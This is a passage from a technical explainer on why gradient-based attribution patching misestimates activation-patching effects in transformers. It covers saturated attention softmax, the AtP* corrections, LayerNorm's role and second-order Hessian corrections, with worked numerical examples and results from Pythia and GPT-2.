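Take a single query, and let $s_k$ be its attention score with key $k$. Suppose a patch replaces the key at position $t$ and leaves the query and all the other keys as they were in the base run. The exponentials of the other scores then add up to a constant $Z$, and the weight on position $t$ is

$$p = \frac{e^{s_t}}{e^{s_t} + Z} = \sigma(s_t - \log Z).$$

When only one score changes, its attention weight $p$ is a sigmoid of that score, with slope $p(1-p)$. The score is the product of the query and the key, so it is linear in the key. Any error in the estimated weight therefore comes from the softmax.

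Suppose the patch raises the weight $p$ from 0.001 to 0.9. Inverting the sigmoid gives the score relative to $\log Z$ as $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which rises by 9.10, from −6.91 to 2.20. The slope in the base run is 0.001 × 0.999, or 0.000999, so the estimated rise in the weight is 0.000999 × 9.10, or 0.009. The true rise is 0.899, about a hundred times larger. If each unit of weight on this token adds 5 to the difference between two logits, the patch raises that difference by 4.5, but the estimate is 0.045. Adding a second-order term for the change in slope increases the estimated rise in the weight only to 0.050.

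Other starting points give very different errors.

| Weight in base run | Weight after patch | Change in score | Estimated change in weight | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.9 | 9.10 | 0.009 | 0.899 |
| 0.9 | 0.001 | −9.10 | −0.819 | −0.899 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.69 | 0.356 | 0.400 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.549 | 0.400 |
| 0.5 | 0.999 | 6.91 | 1.727 | 0.499 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 13.81 | 0.014 | 0.998 |
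| 0.999 | 0.001 | −13.81 | −0.014 | −0.998 |

For a change in attention weight from 0.3 to 0.7, which Nanda treats as safe, the first-order estimate is 11 per cent too small. For changes that start at 0.5, where the sigmoid is steepest, the estimate is too large. The estimated change for a rise from 0.5 to 0.999 is 1.727, which is impossible because a weight cannot exceed 1.

### The gradient depends on the base run

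The first two rows of the table have the same endpoints, but an estimate from the low end captures 1 per cent of the change and an estimate from the high end captures 91 per cent. If a head gives the decisive token a weight of 0.9 on the clean prompt and 0.001 on the corrupted one, an estimate from Nanda's corrupted base run would probably miss that token's key. An estimate from the clean base run, which Kramár and colleagues use, would probably find it. In practice, the queries and the other keys usually also differ between the prompts, so patches in the two directions rarely have exactly the same endpoints.

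The estimate from a starting weight of 0.9 is good partly by luck. As the score falls, the slope first rises from 0.09 to 0.25 and then drops towards zero, so the two errors from treating it as constant nearly cancel. If the weight starts at 0.99 instead, the estimate is −0.114 against a true change of −0.989.

Changing the base run doesn't help when the attention weight moves between 0.001 and 0.999. The softmax is nearly flat at both ends, so the estimate captures only 1.4 per cent of the change in either direction. A head that switches almost all its attention from one token to another between prompts is therefore hard to detect from either run. Taking gradients in both runs and keeping the larger estimate would detect the change for the key whose weight moves between 0.001 and 0.9, but not for this one.

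### How far a score must move

*Whose Effect Is It?* proves that an attention weight starting at a small value $a$ becomes large only once its score has risen by about $\log(1/a)$, which is 6.9 for $a = 0.001$. The paper uses this threshold to explain how a learned direction in the residual stream can raise attention that an ordinary patch leaves low, but it applies to any change in a single score.

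| Rise in score | Weight after the rise | True change | First-order estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 0.052 | 0.051 | 0.004 |
| 6 | 0.288 | 0.287 | 0.006 |
| 8 | 0.749 | 0.748 | 0.008 |

Below the threshold, the weight grows almost exponentially with the score, while the estimate grows linearly. The error also grows quickly as the starting weight shrinks. A starting weight of 0.0001 has a threshold of 9.2, only 2.3 higher than for a weight of 0.001, but its slope is ten times smaller. If a patch raises the weight from 0.0001 to 0.9, the estimated change is about 790 times too small.

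Small weights are unavoidable in long prompts. The weights from one query sum to 1, so in a prompt of 1,024 tokens at most nine of them can exceed 0.1. A head that spreads its attention evenly gives each token a weight of about 0.001, so the softmax can be nearly flat in every score even when the head doesn't strongly favour any token. This flatness alone does no harm, because if a patch leaves a tiny weight tiny, the true change in the weight is small too. A false negative occurs only if the patch also moves the score by an amount close to the threshold, and we can't work out how often that happens in a trained model by arithmetic alone.

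### Missed keys and queries in Pythia

Kramár and colleagues looked for such cases in Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They treated the query, key, value and output of every attention head at every token position as a separate component, and measured exact effects to compare with the estimates. Most of their experiments used three pairs of prompts:

| Pair | Base run | Source run |
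|---|---|---|
| City | "City: Barcelona, Country:" | "City: Beijing, Country:" |
| Names | "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to" | The same opening, then "Ashley gave a drink to" |
| Random | A passage from a large text collection | An unrelated passage |

They also used 120 pairs for the name task and 100 pairs in which the model chooses between "a" and "an".

They measured output as the negative log-probability of the base prompt's correct next token. They chose city and random prompts that the smallest model predicted well, so this measure may itself have been nearly flat, but this doesn't change how the estimates rank. They also compared three output measures on the name task in Pythia-12B and found little sign that the choice mattered.

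For the city pair in Pythia-12B, a plot of each attention component's true rank against its estimated rank shows many components with large effects but low estimates. These false negatives were especially common among keys and queries. Patching many of the missed keys and queries caused a large change in at least one attention weight, which fits the idea that the softmax was saturated in the base run.

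The colours alone are weak evidence, because a key that shifts attention a long way is more likely to have a large effect, and only components with large effects can count as false negatives. Repeating the ranking with an exact softmax, while changing nothing else in the calculation, provides better evidence. This change accounted for most of the reduction in false negatives that the paper's corrections achieved on this pair of prompts, so much of the error comes from the softmax. But the plot covers only one pair in one model, so it cannot show how common saturated attention is.

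### Recomputing the softmax

For keys and queries, Kramár and colleagues propose computing the exact softmax, the first step after the patch, and using the gradient only from the attention weights onward.

For a query, the procedure has three steps. The researcher combines the query from the source run with the keys from the base run, applies the softmax to the resulting scores, and subtracts the base run's weights. Multiplying each difference by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight gives the estimate. Write $p_k$ for the base run's weight on key $k$, $\tilde p_k$ for the recomputed weight, and $g_k = \partial M/\partial p_k$ for the gradient. The estimate is

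$$\hat{\Delta}_{\text{query}} = \sum_k (\tilde p_k - p_k)\, g_k.$$

A new query changes all the scores at once, so the softmax no longer reduces to a sigmoid, but it can saturate in the same way. Suppose the base run's weights on three keys are 0.998, 0.001 and 0.001, and the new query lowers the first score by 5 and raises the second by 5. The second weight rises by 0.950, from 0.001 to 0.951. The ordinary first-order estimate of that rise is 0.010, while the corrected method uses the true value.

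For a key, every query that can attend to it may respond. The researcher puts the source run's key at position $t$, recomputes the weights for each of these queries, and adds up the results:

$$\hat{\Delta}_{\text{key}} = \sum_q \sum_k \left(\tilde p^{(t)}_{qk} - p_{qk}\right) g_{qk},$$

where $\tilde p^{(t)}_{qk}$ is the weight that query $q$ gives to key $k$ after the swap. Doing this directly for a prompt of $T$ tokens takes on the order of $T^3$ operations per head, because each of the $T$ keys requires up to $T$ softmaxes with up to $T$ entries each.

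The sigmoid provides a shortcut. When only the score of key $t$ changes, the other weights shrink or grow together and keep their proportions. One number, the change in the weight on $t$, therefore determines all the others. The contribution of query $q$ becomes

$$\frac{\tilde p_{qt} - p_{qt}}{1 - p_{qt}}\,\big(g_{qt} - b_q\big), \qquad b_q = \sum_k p_{qk}\,g_{qk},$$

where $\tilde p_{qt}$ is the sigmoid of the old log-odds plus the change in score. This takes on the order of $T^2$ operations per head. For a 1,000-token prompt, that is a reduction by a factor of about a thousand.

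The ordinary estimate for the same query is $p_{qt}\,(g_{qt} - b_q)\,\delta_{qt}$, where $\delta_{qt}$ is the change in score. The correction replaces the local slope $p(1-p)$ with the average slope $(\tilde p - p)/\delta$, which is DeepLIFT's Rescale rule applied to a single sigmoid. In the example where a weight rises from 0.001 to 0.9, and the gradient is 5 for that weight and 0 for the others, the corrected estimate is 4.5 instead of 0.045. The corrected estimate is exact if the rest of the network is linear.

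The factor $g_{qt} - b_q$ is unchanged, and it can make the gradient small even when the attention weight is not small. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out that the terms in this factor also vanish when different attention weights have similar gradients.

Correcting all the queries and keys adds less than two forward passes of computation to ordinary attribution patching, no matter how many heads the model has. Kramár and colleagues recommend using this correction alone for attention components when results are averaged over many prompt pairs.

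### Components that act through a later head's attention

The correction has the same limit as measuring a neuron after its activation function, because it does not improve the scores of the earlier components that feed the queries and keys. In GPT-2 Small's name task, for example, heads in layers 7 and 8 supply information that later heads use in their queries. If the later softmax is saturated in the base run, those earlier heads can still rank near the bottom.

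Kramár and colleagues describe an extension that scores the connection between each pair of components and recomputes the later softmax for each change an earlier component makes. On a 99-token prompt, scoring connections into queries and keys takes about 50 times as many multiplications as the ordinary estimate. They calculated the computation required for several model sizes but report no test of the extension's accuracy.

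How much this gap matters depends on how much of a patch's effect passes through later attention weights. *Whose Effect Is It?* measures this on 78 tasks in six models with 124 million to about 1 billion parameters. Each patch replaced the whole residual stream at one token position and layer. The study ran each patch normally, then again with every later attention weight frozen at its base-run value. With the weights frozen, 90 per cent of the effect remained, summed over 18,221 combinations of task, model, position and layer.

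An estimate that ignored every later change in attention would therefore miss only about a tenth of the total effect in these experiments. This average can hide individual patches that act mainly through attention, and positive and negative effects can cancel in the sum. The figure also does not cover patches to a single query or key, which act entirely through that head's attention weights.

Attention mattered more where the first-order estimate failed badly. *Whose Effect Is It?* also trained directions in the residual stream so that swapping only the part of the state along one of them would produce the source run's answer. It used the gradients to calculate the largest effect any single direction could have if the network responded linearly. At 4,894 of the 18,221 locations, at least one trained direction exceeded this maximum, and freezing attention removed 85 per cent of the trained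 directions' effect there. Training had selected these directions for large effects, so they don't represent ordinary patches. But they are good evidence that changes in attention can make an effect far larger than its linear estimate.

### Effects that cancel

Kramár and colleagues found another kind of false negative that doesn't require a saturated weight. A component can affect the output directly, by adding to the residual stream that the final layer reads, and indirectly, by changing what later layers compute. These effects can have opposite signs.

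Suppose a component has a direct effect of 1 and an indirect effect of −0.9, so its total effect is 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10 per cent, the estimate is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which understates the total effect by 90 per cent. The initial error still comes from curvature in a GELU or softmax, but that curvature can be mild, and recomputing the component's own softmax would not remove the error.

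Their remedy, GradDrop, breaks up the cancellation. For each layer $\ell$ in turn, it sets the gradient through that layer's output to zero and recomputes the estimate for every component. It then averages the sizes of the results:

$$\hat c = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \big|\hat\Delta_{\ell}\big|,$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and $\hat\Delta_\ell$ is the estimate without layer $\ell$. The divisor is $L-1$ because removing the component's own layer always gives zero.

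Suppose the model in the example has 24 layers and the whole indirect effect passes through one of them. Removing that layer leaves the direct effect of 1. Removing the component's own layer gives 0, and removing any of the other 22 gives 0.01. The sum is 1.22 and the score is 0.053. This is about half the true effect but five times the original estimate, which may be enough to lift the component into the part of the list that an experimenter checks.

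GradDrop can also produce false positives by raising the score of a component whose effects really do cancel. If a component has a direct effect of 1 and an indirect effect of −1 through one layer, its total effect is 0, but its GradDrop score is 0.043.

The experiments partly support this explanation. In Pythia-12B on the city pair, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the three neurons with the worst false negatives. Kramár and colleagues divided each neuron's direct effect by its total effect, so that a ratio well above 1 indicates cancellation. The median ratio was 0.77 among neurons with a direct connection to the output, while the three neurons had ratios of 5.35, 12.2 and 0. At a ratio of 12.2, an error of only 9 per cent in the indirect effect is enough to reduce the estimated total to zero. The neuron with a ratio of 0 has no direct effect to cancel. Its indirect effects might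 cancel each other, but the ratio doesn't measure that.

GradDrop needs one backward pass per layer, or about half as many if the program reuses intermediate results. Cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompts, so averaging over many prompt pairs reduces GradDrop's benefit.

### Performance of the corrected method

Kramár and colleagues combine the exact softmax with GradDrop and call the result AtP\*. They compared it with ordinary attribution patching, with exact patching in an uninformed order, and with several methods that patch groups of components together. Ordinary attribution patching needed less computation than the alternatives to find the components with the largest effects, and AtP\* improved on it. AtP\* missed a small minority of components. Both gradient methods did only somewhat worse on the random pair, where the two prompts have almost nothing in common.

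Kramár and colleagues found that AtP\* did notably worse on the name task when they reversed the patch and put clean activations into the corrupted run, and they say they have no satisfactory explanation. This dependence on the base run resembles the asymmetry of the sigmoid, but AtP\* already recomputes the softmax for each patched query and key. If saturated attention is responsible, it must be in later heads, where AtP\* still relies on gradients.

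### A bound on what the ranking has missed

Neither correction guarantees that every important component ranks near the top. To limit the size of any remaining error, Kramár and colleagues add a test that doesn't use gradients. They set aside the highest-ranked components, 1,024 in their examples, and draw random subsets of the rest, usually giving each component a 1 or 3 per cent chance of inclusion. They patch each whole subset in one forward pass and record the effect on the output.

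After many draws, each component has two averages, one over the subsets that contained it and one over those that did not. If the components' effects are additive, the difference between these averages is an unbiased estimate of the component's effect. Each forward pass provides information about every component, so the compute required depends on the number of draws rather than directly on the number of components.

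The differences are noisy, so the researchers use them to calculate an upper bound on any missed effect. They choose a threshold $\theta$ and, for each remaining component, test the hypothesis that its effect is at least $\theta$. They use Welch's t-test, which compares two averages whose data may have different amounts of spread. The bound must hold for every remaining component, so they use the least conclusive result. The bound is the smallest $\theta$ they can rule out at a confidence level such as 99 per cent.

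In an example with one pair of prompts, the test found the largest remaining false negative after fairly few draws. In an example with a set of pairs, there was no large false negative, and the bound kept falling with more data. For a set, the test takes far fewer forward passes than measuring 1,024 components exactly on every pair, because each draw can use a different pair.

The bound assumes that effects add, at least approximately. If components interact in pairs, the expected error in a component's estimate is the probability of inclusion times the sum of its interactions with all the others. For example, if the inclusion probability is 1 per cent and a component interacts with 10,000 others by 0.001 each, all in the same direction, its estimate shifts by 0.1. This shift could hide a true effect of 0.1, and drawing more subsets would not correct the error.

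## How far does LayerNorm distort a linear estimate?

Recomputing the attention softmax does not address LayerNorm, another of Nanda's five nonlinearities. GPT-2 Small applies LayerNorm before each of its 12 attention layers and 12 MLP layers and once before the logits, so the effect of an early patch passes through most of these 25 LayerNorms. Nanda calls LayerNorm "a particularly thorny non-linearity" and blames it for much of the error in his largest patches. Heimersheim's *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024) reports that many researchers shared this view. A later experiment tested it by removing LayerNorm from the model, and the errors hardly changed.

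### The gradient of a normalised vector

For a vector $x$ with $H$ entries and mean $\mu$, LayerNorm computes

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} \odot \gamma + \beta, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}(x_h - \mu)^2 + \epsilon}.$$

Here $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned weights and biases, $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. RMSNorm, the other common choice, uses the same formula without subtracting the mean. *DifFRACT* (2026), a method for tracing circuits in diffusion models, notes that subtracting the mean is linear. The weights and biases only apply a fixed scaling and shift, so all the nonlinearity comes from dividing by $\sigma$.

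Write $r$ for the vector after the mean has gone. Apart from $\epsilon$, $\sigma$ is the length $|r|$ divided by $\sqrt{H}$, so the division turns $r$ into a fixed multiple of

$$u = \frac{r}{|r|}.$$

The result always has length 1 and keeps only the direction of $r$. If $r$ changes by a small step $d$, its length changes by $u \cdot d$, which gives the first-order estimate

$$u(r + d) \approx u + \frac{d - (u\cdot d)\,u}{|r|}.$$

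The numerator is the component of $d$ perpendicular to $r$. The slope is therefore zero along $r$ and $1/|r|$ in every direction perpendicular to $r$.

Normalisation stays flat however far the vector stretches, so a zero slope here has a different meaning than it does in a saturated unit such as an inactive ReLU, which is flat only up to its threshold. If $r$ grows from (3, 0) to (6, 0), $u$ stays at (1, 0), so an estimate of zero is correct. Along this line, the estimate fails only if the step passes through the origin, for example to (−3, 0), which reverses $u$.

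A small gradient perpendicular to a long vector is also correct. A perpendicular step of length 1 turns a vector of length 10 by 5.7 degrees, but a vector of length 100 by only 0.57 degrees. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the residual stream of GPT-2 Medium, the length of the vector at the first token grows from about 500 to 3,600, close to ten times the length of the vectors at other tokens. A small addition to the stream therefore changes the normalised vector at the first token about a tenth as much as it would at other tokens, and the gradient is smaller by the same factor.

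### What the estimate leaves out

The estimate goes wrong when a patch rotates the vector by a large angle. Suppose $r$ is (3, 0) in the base run, so $u$ is (1, 0), and $r$ is (0, 3) in the source run. The step $d$ is (−3, 3), and $u \cdot d$ is −3. Removing the part of $d$ along $r$ leaves (0, 3), and dividing by the base length of $r$, which is 3, gives (0, 1). The estimate of the new $u$ is (1, 1), but the true value is (0, 1). The estimate includes the component that the patch added but does not remove the old one.

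How much this matters depends on how the later layers use the vector. If the first coordinate supports "John", the second supports "Mary", and the output is $u_2 - u_1$, the patch raises the output by 2 but the estimate is 1. If the output depends only on $u_2$, the estimate is exact. If it depends only on $u_1$, the true change is −1 but the estimate is 0, so the estimate is a false negative.

More generally, suppose the source vector has the same length as the base vector and lies at an angle $\theta$ to it. The true change in $u$ is $(\cos\theta - 1,\ \sin\theta)$, and the estimated change is $(0,\ \sin\theta)$. The estimate misses a component of length $1 - \cos\theta$, which is a fraction $\sin(\theta/2)$ of the length of the true change. This fraction is 5 per cent at 6 degrees, 50 per cent at 60 degrees and 71 per cent at 90 degrees.

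A patch can also shrink the normalized value of a coordinate that it doesn't change. If $r$ moves from (3, 0) to (3, 4), the first coordinate stays at 3, but the vector's length rises from 3 to 5, so $u_1$ falls from 1 to 0.6. The gradient estimate leaves $u_1$ at 1, because a step perpendicular to $r$ does not change the vector's length to first order.

### Why large patches suffer more

If a head's output changes by a tenth of the length of the residual stream, at right angles to it, the true new $u$ is (0.995, 0.0995) and the estimate is (1, 0.1), an error of about 5 per cent of the change. The right angle is a reasonable assumption because two unrelated vectors in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. Nanda adds that most of the residual stream is unrelated to the circuit under study. He therefore expects LayerNorm to do little harm to small patches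 and a lot of harm to patches that replace the whole stream.

Nanda's results on the name-completion task in GPT-2 Small fit this expectation. The estimates worked for individual heads and most layer outputs but were poor for the whole residual stream. LayerNorm divides by the length of the residual stream vector, so the effect of a patch depends on its size relative to everything else in the stream at that point. Nanda gives this as the reason the estimates are also poor for early outputs, such as the first MLP layer's. Even for the whole stream, the estimates gave a rough picture of where the important information was.

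Zhang and Wang list LayerNorm "in its operating regime" among the mostly linear operations that follow a patched component. They measured attention heads, neurons and MLP outputs, not the whole residual stream, so this doesn't conflict with Nanda's results.

Nanda was surprised that LayerNorm caused trouble near the end of the model. He had expected patches to the residual stream there to be almost perfectly linear, because the difference between two logits is a linear function of the final normalised vector. The size of the error from the final LayerNorm can be calculated. Let $L$ be the logit difference in the base run and $L'$ the logit difference in the source run, leaving constant terms aside. If the two final vectors have equal lengths and a cosine similarity of $c$, the true effect of swapping them is $L' - L$, but the estimate is

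$$L' - cL.$$

The error is therefore $(1-c)L$ in size. If the patch reverses the model's preference from −3 to 3, the true effect is 6. The estimate is 5.7 for $c = 0.9$, 4.5 for $c = 0.5$ and 3 for $c = 0$. Two prompts that differ only in a name may well produce similar final vectors, in which case the final LayerNorm would cause only a small error.

Interactions between features could also explain the poor estimates on large patches. Swapping a whole residual stream changes many features at once, so the interactions that a first-order estimate misses matter more. Worse estimates on large patches than on small ones are therefore consistent with LayerNorm being the cause, but don't show that it is.

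### Holding the normalisation factor constant

Nanda suggests correcting for this by treating each normalisation factor as a constant when computing gradients. A program can save the factors from the base run and reuse them, which makes LayerNorm a linear function. In the example where $r$ moves from (3, 0) to (0, 3), dividing the new vector by the old length gives (0, 1), which is exactly right. Nanda considers the correction justified if the model doesn't use normalisation as a meaningful part of its computation, and "pretty broken" if it does.

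GPT-2 uses LayerNorm's nonlinearity in at least one way. Baroni and colleagues studied three "confidence neurons" in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Medium, which have large weights and affect all the logits about equally. Shifting every logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged, so these neurons must act mainly in another way. They can increase the norm of the residual stream, which makes LayerNorm shrink the differences between logits and leaves the model less confident. When Baroni and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average, the model's prediction error rose. The same replacement had no effect in a version of the model without LayerNorm.

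Holding the factor constant would hide this kind of effect. Suppose the first coordinate of $r$ determines the prediction, the second is the neuron's contribution, and $r$ moves from (3, 1) to (3, 4). Then $u_1$ falls by 0.349, from 0.949 to 0.600. The ordinary gradient gives a fall of 0.285, or 82 per cent of the true change, because the neuron is already contributing in the base run. With a constant factor, the estimated change is zero.

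Kramár and colleagues worked out when the correction helps in a model consisting only of the step $n/|n|$. They measured the distance between the estimated vector and the true one. The table applies their comparison to four changes that start from (3, 0).

| New vector | True $u$ | Ordinary estimate | Error | Constant-factor estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | (2, 0) | 1 |
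| (0, 3) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| (3, 0.3) | (0.995, 0.0995) | (1, 0.1) | 0.005 | (1, 0.1) | 0.005 |
| (3.3, 0.3) | (0.996, 0.091) | (1, 0.1) | 0.010 | (1.1, 0.1) | 0.105 |

Treating LayerNorm's scaling factor as constant works well when the vector turns but keeps its length. It makes no difference when the step is exactly at right angles to the old vector. It works badly when the length changes, because the estimate then includes stretching as a real change in the output.

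Their two error formulas also give an exact condition. Scale the base vector to length 1, let $x$ be the component of the new vector along the old one, and let $c$ be the cosine similarity between the two. Holding the factor constant reduces the error when

$$2c - 1 < x < 1.$$

For a small patch with $c = 0.995$, the correction helps only if $x$ lies between 0.99 and 1, so even a slight change in length makes it harmful. If $c$ is below one half, the lower limit is negative and most replacements of similar length fall within the range. Kramár and colleagues conclude that the correction would generally not help with the small components they studied, but would probably help with patches to the whole residual stream. They did not test this in a language model.

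*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* recommends holding the LayerNorm factor constant for a different reason. When a component shrinks, the residual stream usually becomes shorter, and LayerNorm amplifies the contributions of all the other components. The paper argues that gradients include this compensation and therefore understate the component's importance, but activation patching includes it too. Holding the factor constant, as several attribution methods do in the backward pass, is reasonable for measuring a component's contribution before any compensation, but an estimate meant to predict the result of a patch should include the change in scale.

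### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

Baroni and colleagues tested how much LayerNorm contributes to the error. They replaced $\sigma$ with a constant, its average over many tokens, which makes each LayerNorm linear. Doing this to every LayerNorm at once ruined the model, so they changed one at a time and continued training after each step to let the model adapt. They also added a penalty that kept the lengths of the residual stream vectors similar across tokens.

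The method worked on all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. For GPT-2 Small, it took 300 training steps. The researchers compared the result with a control model that had the same amount of extra training but kept its LayerNorms. On held-out text, the average loss (the negative log-probability of the correct next token) was 3.080 without LayerNorm and 3.013 in the control. The original model, without the extra training, had a loss of 3.101.

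They then ran attribution patching on the original GPT-2 Small, the control and the model without LayerNorm. They used 480 name-completion prompts with varied names, places and objects, and paired each with versions that had the names in a different order. Before each block, they patched the clean run's residual stream into the corrupted run, one token position at a time. They chose these large patches because attribution patching is known to do badly on them. For each block, they summed the absolute errors over all token positions and subtracted the total for the model without LayerNorm from the total for the control. A positive difference would mean that removing LayerNorm made the estimates more accurate.

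The estimates became slightly less accurate, with an average difference of −0.026 and a standard deviation of 0.082 across blocks. If the 12 blocks were independent, the standard error of the average would be about 0.024, so the result is consistent with no change. The original model's estimates also looked very similar to those of the other two. Baroni and colleagues conclude that the limits of attribution patching probably come from nonlinearities other than LayerNorm. Saturated attention is one candidate, though the experiment did not test it.

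Removing LayerNorm had a large effect on another technique, direct logit attribution, which estimates how much a component adds to a logit without passing through later layers. It divides the component's output by the normalisation factor from the ordinary run and multiplies the result by the weights that produce the logits. To find the exact direct effect, one subtracts the component's output from the final residual stream, applies LayerNorm again and measures the change in the logit. Baroni and colleagues compared the estimate with the exact effect for every attention head on 1,000 passages of 512 tokens.

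| Model | Mean error as a share of mean exact effect |
|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 Small | 49.07% |
| Control | 57.85% |
| Without LayerNorm | 0% |

### Why one error disappeared and the other did not

The final LayerNorm is the only nonlinearity between a component and its direct effect on a logit. Removing it makes that route linear and the two calculations equivalent, so the error had to fall to zero. A patch to the residual stream before an early block also passes through attention softmaxes, products of attention weights and values, and GELUs. These remain when LayerNorm is removed, and any of them can change slope during the patch.

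The 49 per cent also doesn't measure the error of a gradient estimate. Direct logit attribution holds the normalisation factor constant, but attribution patching normally includes the gradient through it. Suppose the logit of the correct token is 20, a head contributes 0.5 of it by direct logit attribution, and removing the head makes the final vector 1 per cent shorter. LayerNorm then scales the remaining 19.5 up to 19.5/0.99, or 19.70. The head's exact direct effect is therefore about 0.30, and direct logit attribution overstates it by 65 per cent. The ordinary gradient subtracts 1 per cent of the logit of 20, or 0.20, from 0.5 and also gives about 0.30. Direct logit attribution can therefore be far off for a head even when a gradient estimate of its direct effect is accurate.

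LayerNorm was removed from all four sizes of GPT-2, but the attribution test used only GPT-2 Small, one task and patches to the residual stream. The paired prompts contain the same names in different orders. If their residual streams point in similar directions, LayerNorm would have caused little error to begin with, and less similar prompts could give a different result. The experiment does not measure how LayerNorm affects estimates for single heads or neurons, although the geometry suggests the effect should be smaller there.

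Fine-tuning also changed the rest of the network. In GPT-2 Medium, the first token's vector was no longer much longer than the others, and the model became more confident in its predictions. The control model accounts for the extra training, but not for changes that compensate for the missing normalisation. If removing LayerNorm eliminated some error but made the remaining nonlinearities more strongly curved, the total error could stay the same. To test for this, one could keep the original weights and hold LayerNorm's scale factors constant in both the exact patches and the gradients.

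*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) used a similar intervention to study backup heads in GPT-2 Small, which are attention heads that contribute more when the heads that normally copy the correct name are removed. The study removed these main heads and ran the model both normally and with every normalisation factor fixed at its value from the intact run. Fixing the factors reduced the growth in the backup heads' contribution from 0.076 to 0.062 on the study's scale, so 81 per cent of it remained. The average change for the other heads fell from about zero to −0.030. Rescaling therefore raises the contributions of the remaining heads in general, but most of the backup heads' response has other causes. This agrees with Baroni and colleagues' finding that LayerNorm is not the main nonlinearity in this task, though the experiment measures the model's response to removing heads and not the error of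 a gradient.

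## Does the error arise at the patched component or further along the network?

Kramár and colleagues trace much of attribution patching's error to the patched component, where a key or query passes through its own saturated softmax. Zhang and Wang argue that the main error comes from how later layers respond to the patch, and that corrections based on the component alone must be incomplete.

### The second-order term

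A second-order estimate assumes that the slope changes at a steady rate along the step. The Hessian $H$ is the table of the output's second derivatives, and each entry gives the rate at which the slope for one coordinate changes as another coordinate moves. Expanding the output around the base run gives the error as

$$\Delta - \hat\Delta = \tfrac12\, d^\top H d + \Phi(d).$$

When $a$ is a single number, the curvature term of the error is $\tfrac12 M''(a)\,d^2$. The remainder $\Phi$ depends on how much the curvature changes along the step. If the Hessian changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then $|\Phi(d)| \le L|d|^3/6$. Halving the step divides the curvature term by four and the bound on the remainder by eight, so for small enough steps the curvature term makes up most of the error.

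The full Hessian is too large to compute, but the correction needs only the product $Hd$. A program computes the gradient with one backward pass, takes its dot product with $d$, and differentiates the result with a second backward pass. This gives $Hd$, and the correction is half the dot product of $Hd$ and $d$. On Pythia-410M this took Zhang and Wang 2.8 times as long as ordinary attribution patching.

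For large patches they divide the step into $K$ equal parts and apply the corrected estimate from the start of each part, $a_k = a + \tfrac{k-1}{K}d$:

$$\hat\Delta_K = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\nabla M(a_k)\cdot\frac{d}{K} + \frac{1}{2K^2}\,d^\top H(a_k)\,d\right].$$

Each of the $K$ parts has a remainder of at most $L|d/K|^3/6$, so the total error is at most $L|d|^3/(6K^2)$. Doubling $K$ cuts this bound to a quarter.

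### A neuron's own curvature

Suppose a neuron's input $z$ passes through an activation function $f$, and the rest of the network turns $f(z)$ into the output through a function $N$. Then $M(z) = N(f(z))$, and by the chain rule

$$M'' = N''\,(f')^2 + N' f''.$$

The term with $N''$ is the curvature of the later layers. The term with $f''$ is the neuron's own curvature, multiplied by the slope of the later layers.

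Zhang and Wang compared the sizes of $M''$ and $f''$ in three models. The correlation was 0.04, and the two differed by factors of 2 to 66. Using $\tfrac12 f''(z)\,d^2$ as a correction produced errors above 750 per cent, far worse than no correction. They conclude that the later layers, rather than the neuron's own nonlinearity, determine the error.

The comparison leaves out $N'$. Two GELU neurons at $z = 0$ both have an $f''$ of 0.80. If every later layer is linear, with a slope of 0.01 for one neuron and 3 for the other, the curvature of the output is 0.008 for the first and 2.4 for the second. All of this curvature comes from the neuron, but $f''$ cannot explain the difference because it is the same for both. A correlation near zero is therefore compatible with an entirely local error. A linear path also transmits all of the neuron's curvature, scaled by the slope, which undermines the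 paper's argument that $M''$ inherits little of $f''$ because most of the later path is linear.

A better test is to compare neurons patched before and after the activation function, since only the first estimate linearises that function. The paper's appendix gives the median relative errors:

| Model | Before, first-order | Before, corrected | After, first-order | After, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
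| Pythia-410M | 35.2% | 11.7% | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 35.4% | 15.6% | 6.2% | 6.1% |

For neurons measured before the activation function, most of the error arises at the neuron. Measuring after the function removes more than 80 per cent of the error without extra computation, and leaves less error than applying the Hessian correction before the function. A result in the appendix also supports this conclusion. In the last layer of Pythia-410M, only the final LayerNorm lies between a neuron's activation function and the logits, and one neuron is too small a part of the residual stream for its effect through LayerNorm to be far from linear. The error for 128 neurons in that layer, measured before the function and with the raw logit as output, was still 33.3 per cent.

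For attention heads, by contrast, all of the error arises downstream, because Zhang and Wang patch a head's output after its softmax, and that output enters the residual stream through a linear map. The error from patching the whole residual stream is also entirely downstream. Its median was 45.4 per cent in Pythia-410M and 42.1 per cent in GPT-2, and the one-step correction reduced these figures to 13.6 and 14.2 per cent. Downstream curvature can therefore be large, at least for large patches. In GPT-2, the estimated $L$ also falls from 0.065 in the first layer to 0.0001 in the last, as one would expect if each later layer adds curvature, although Gemma-2-2B has no such trend.

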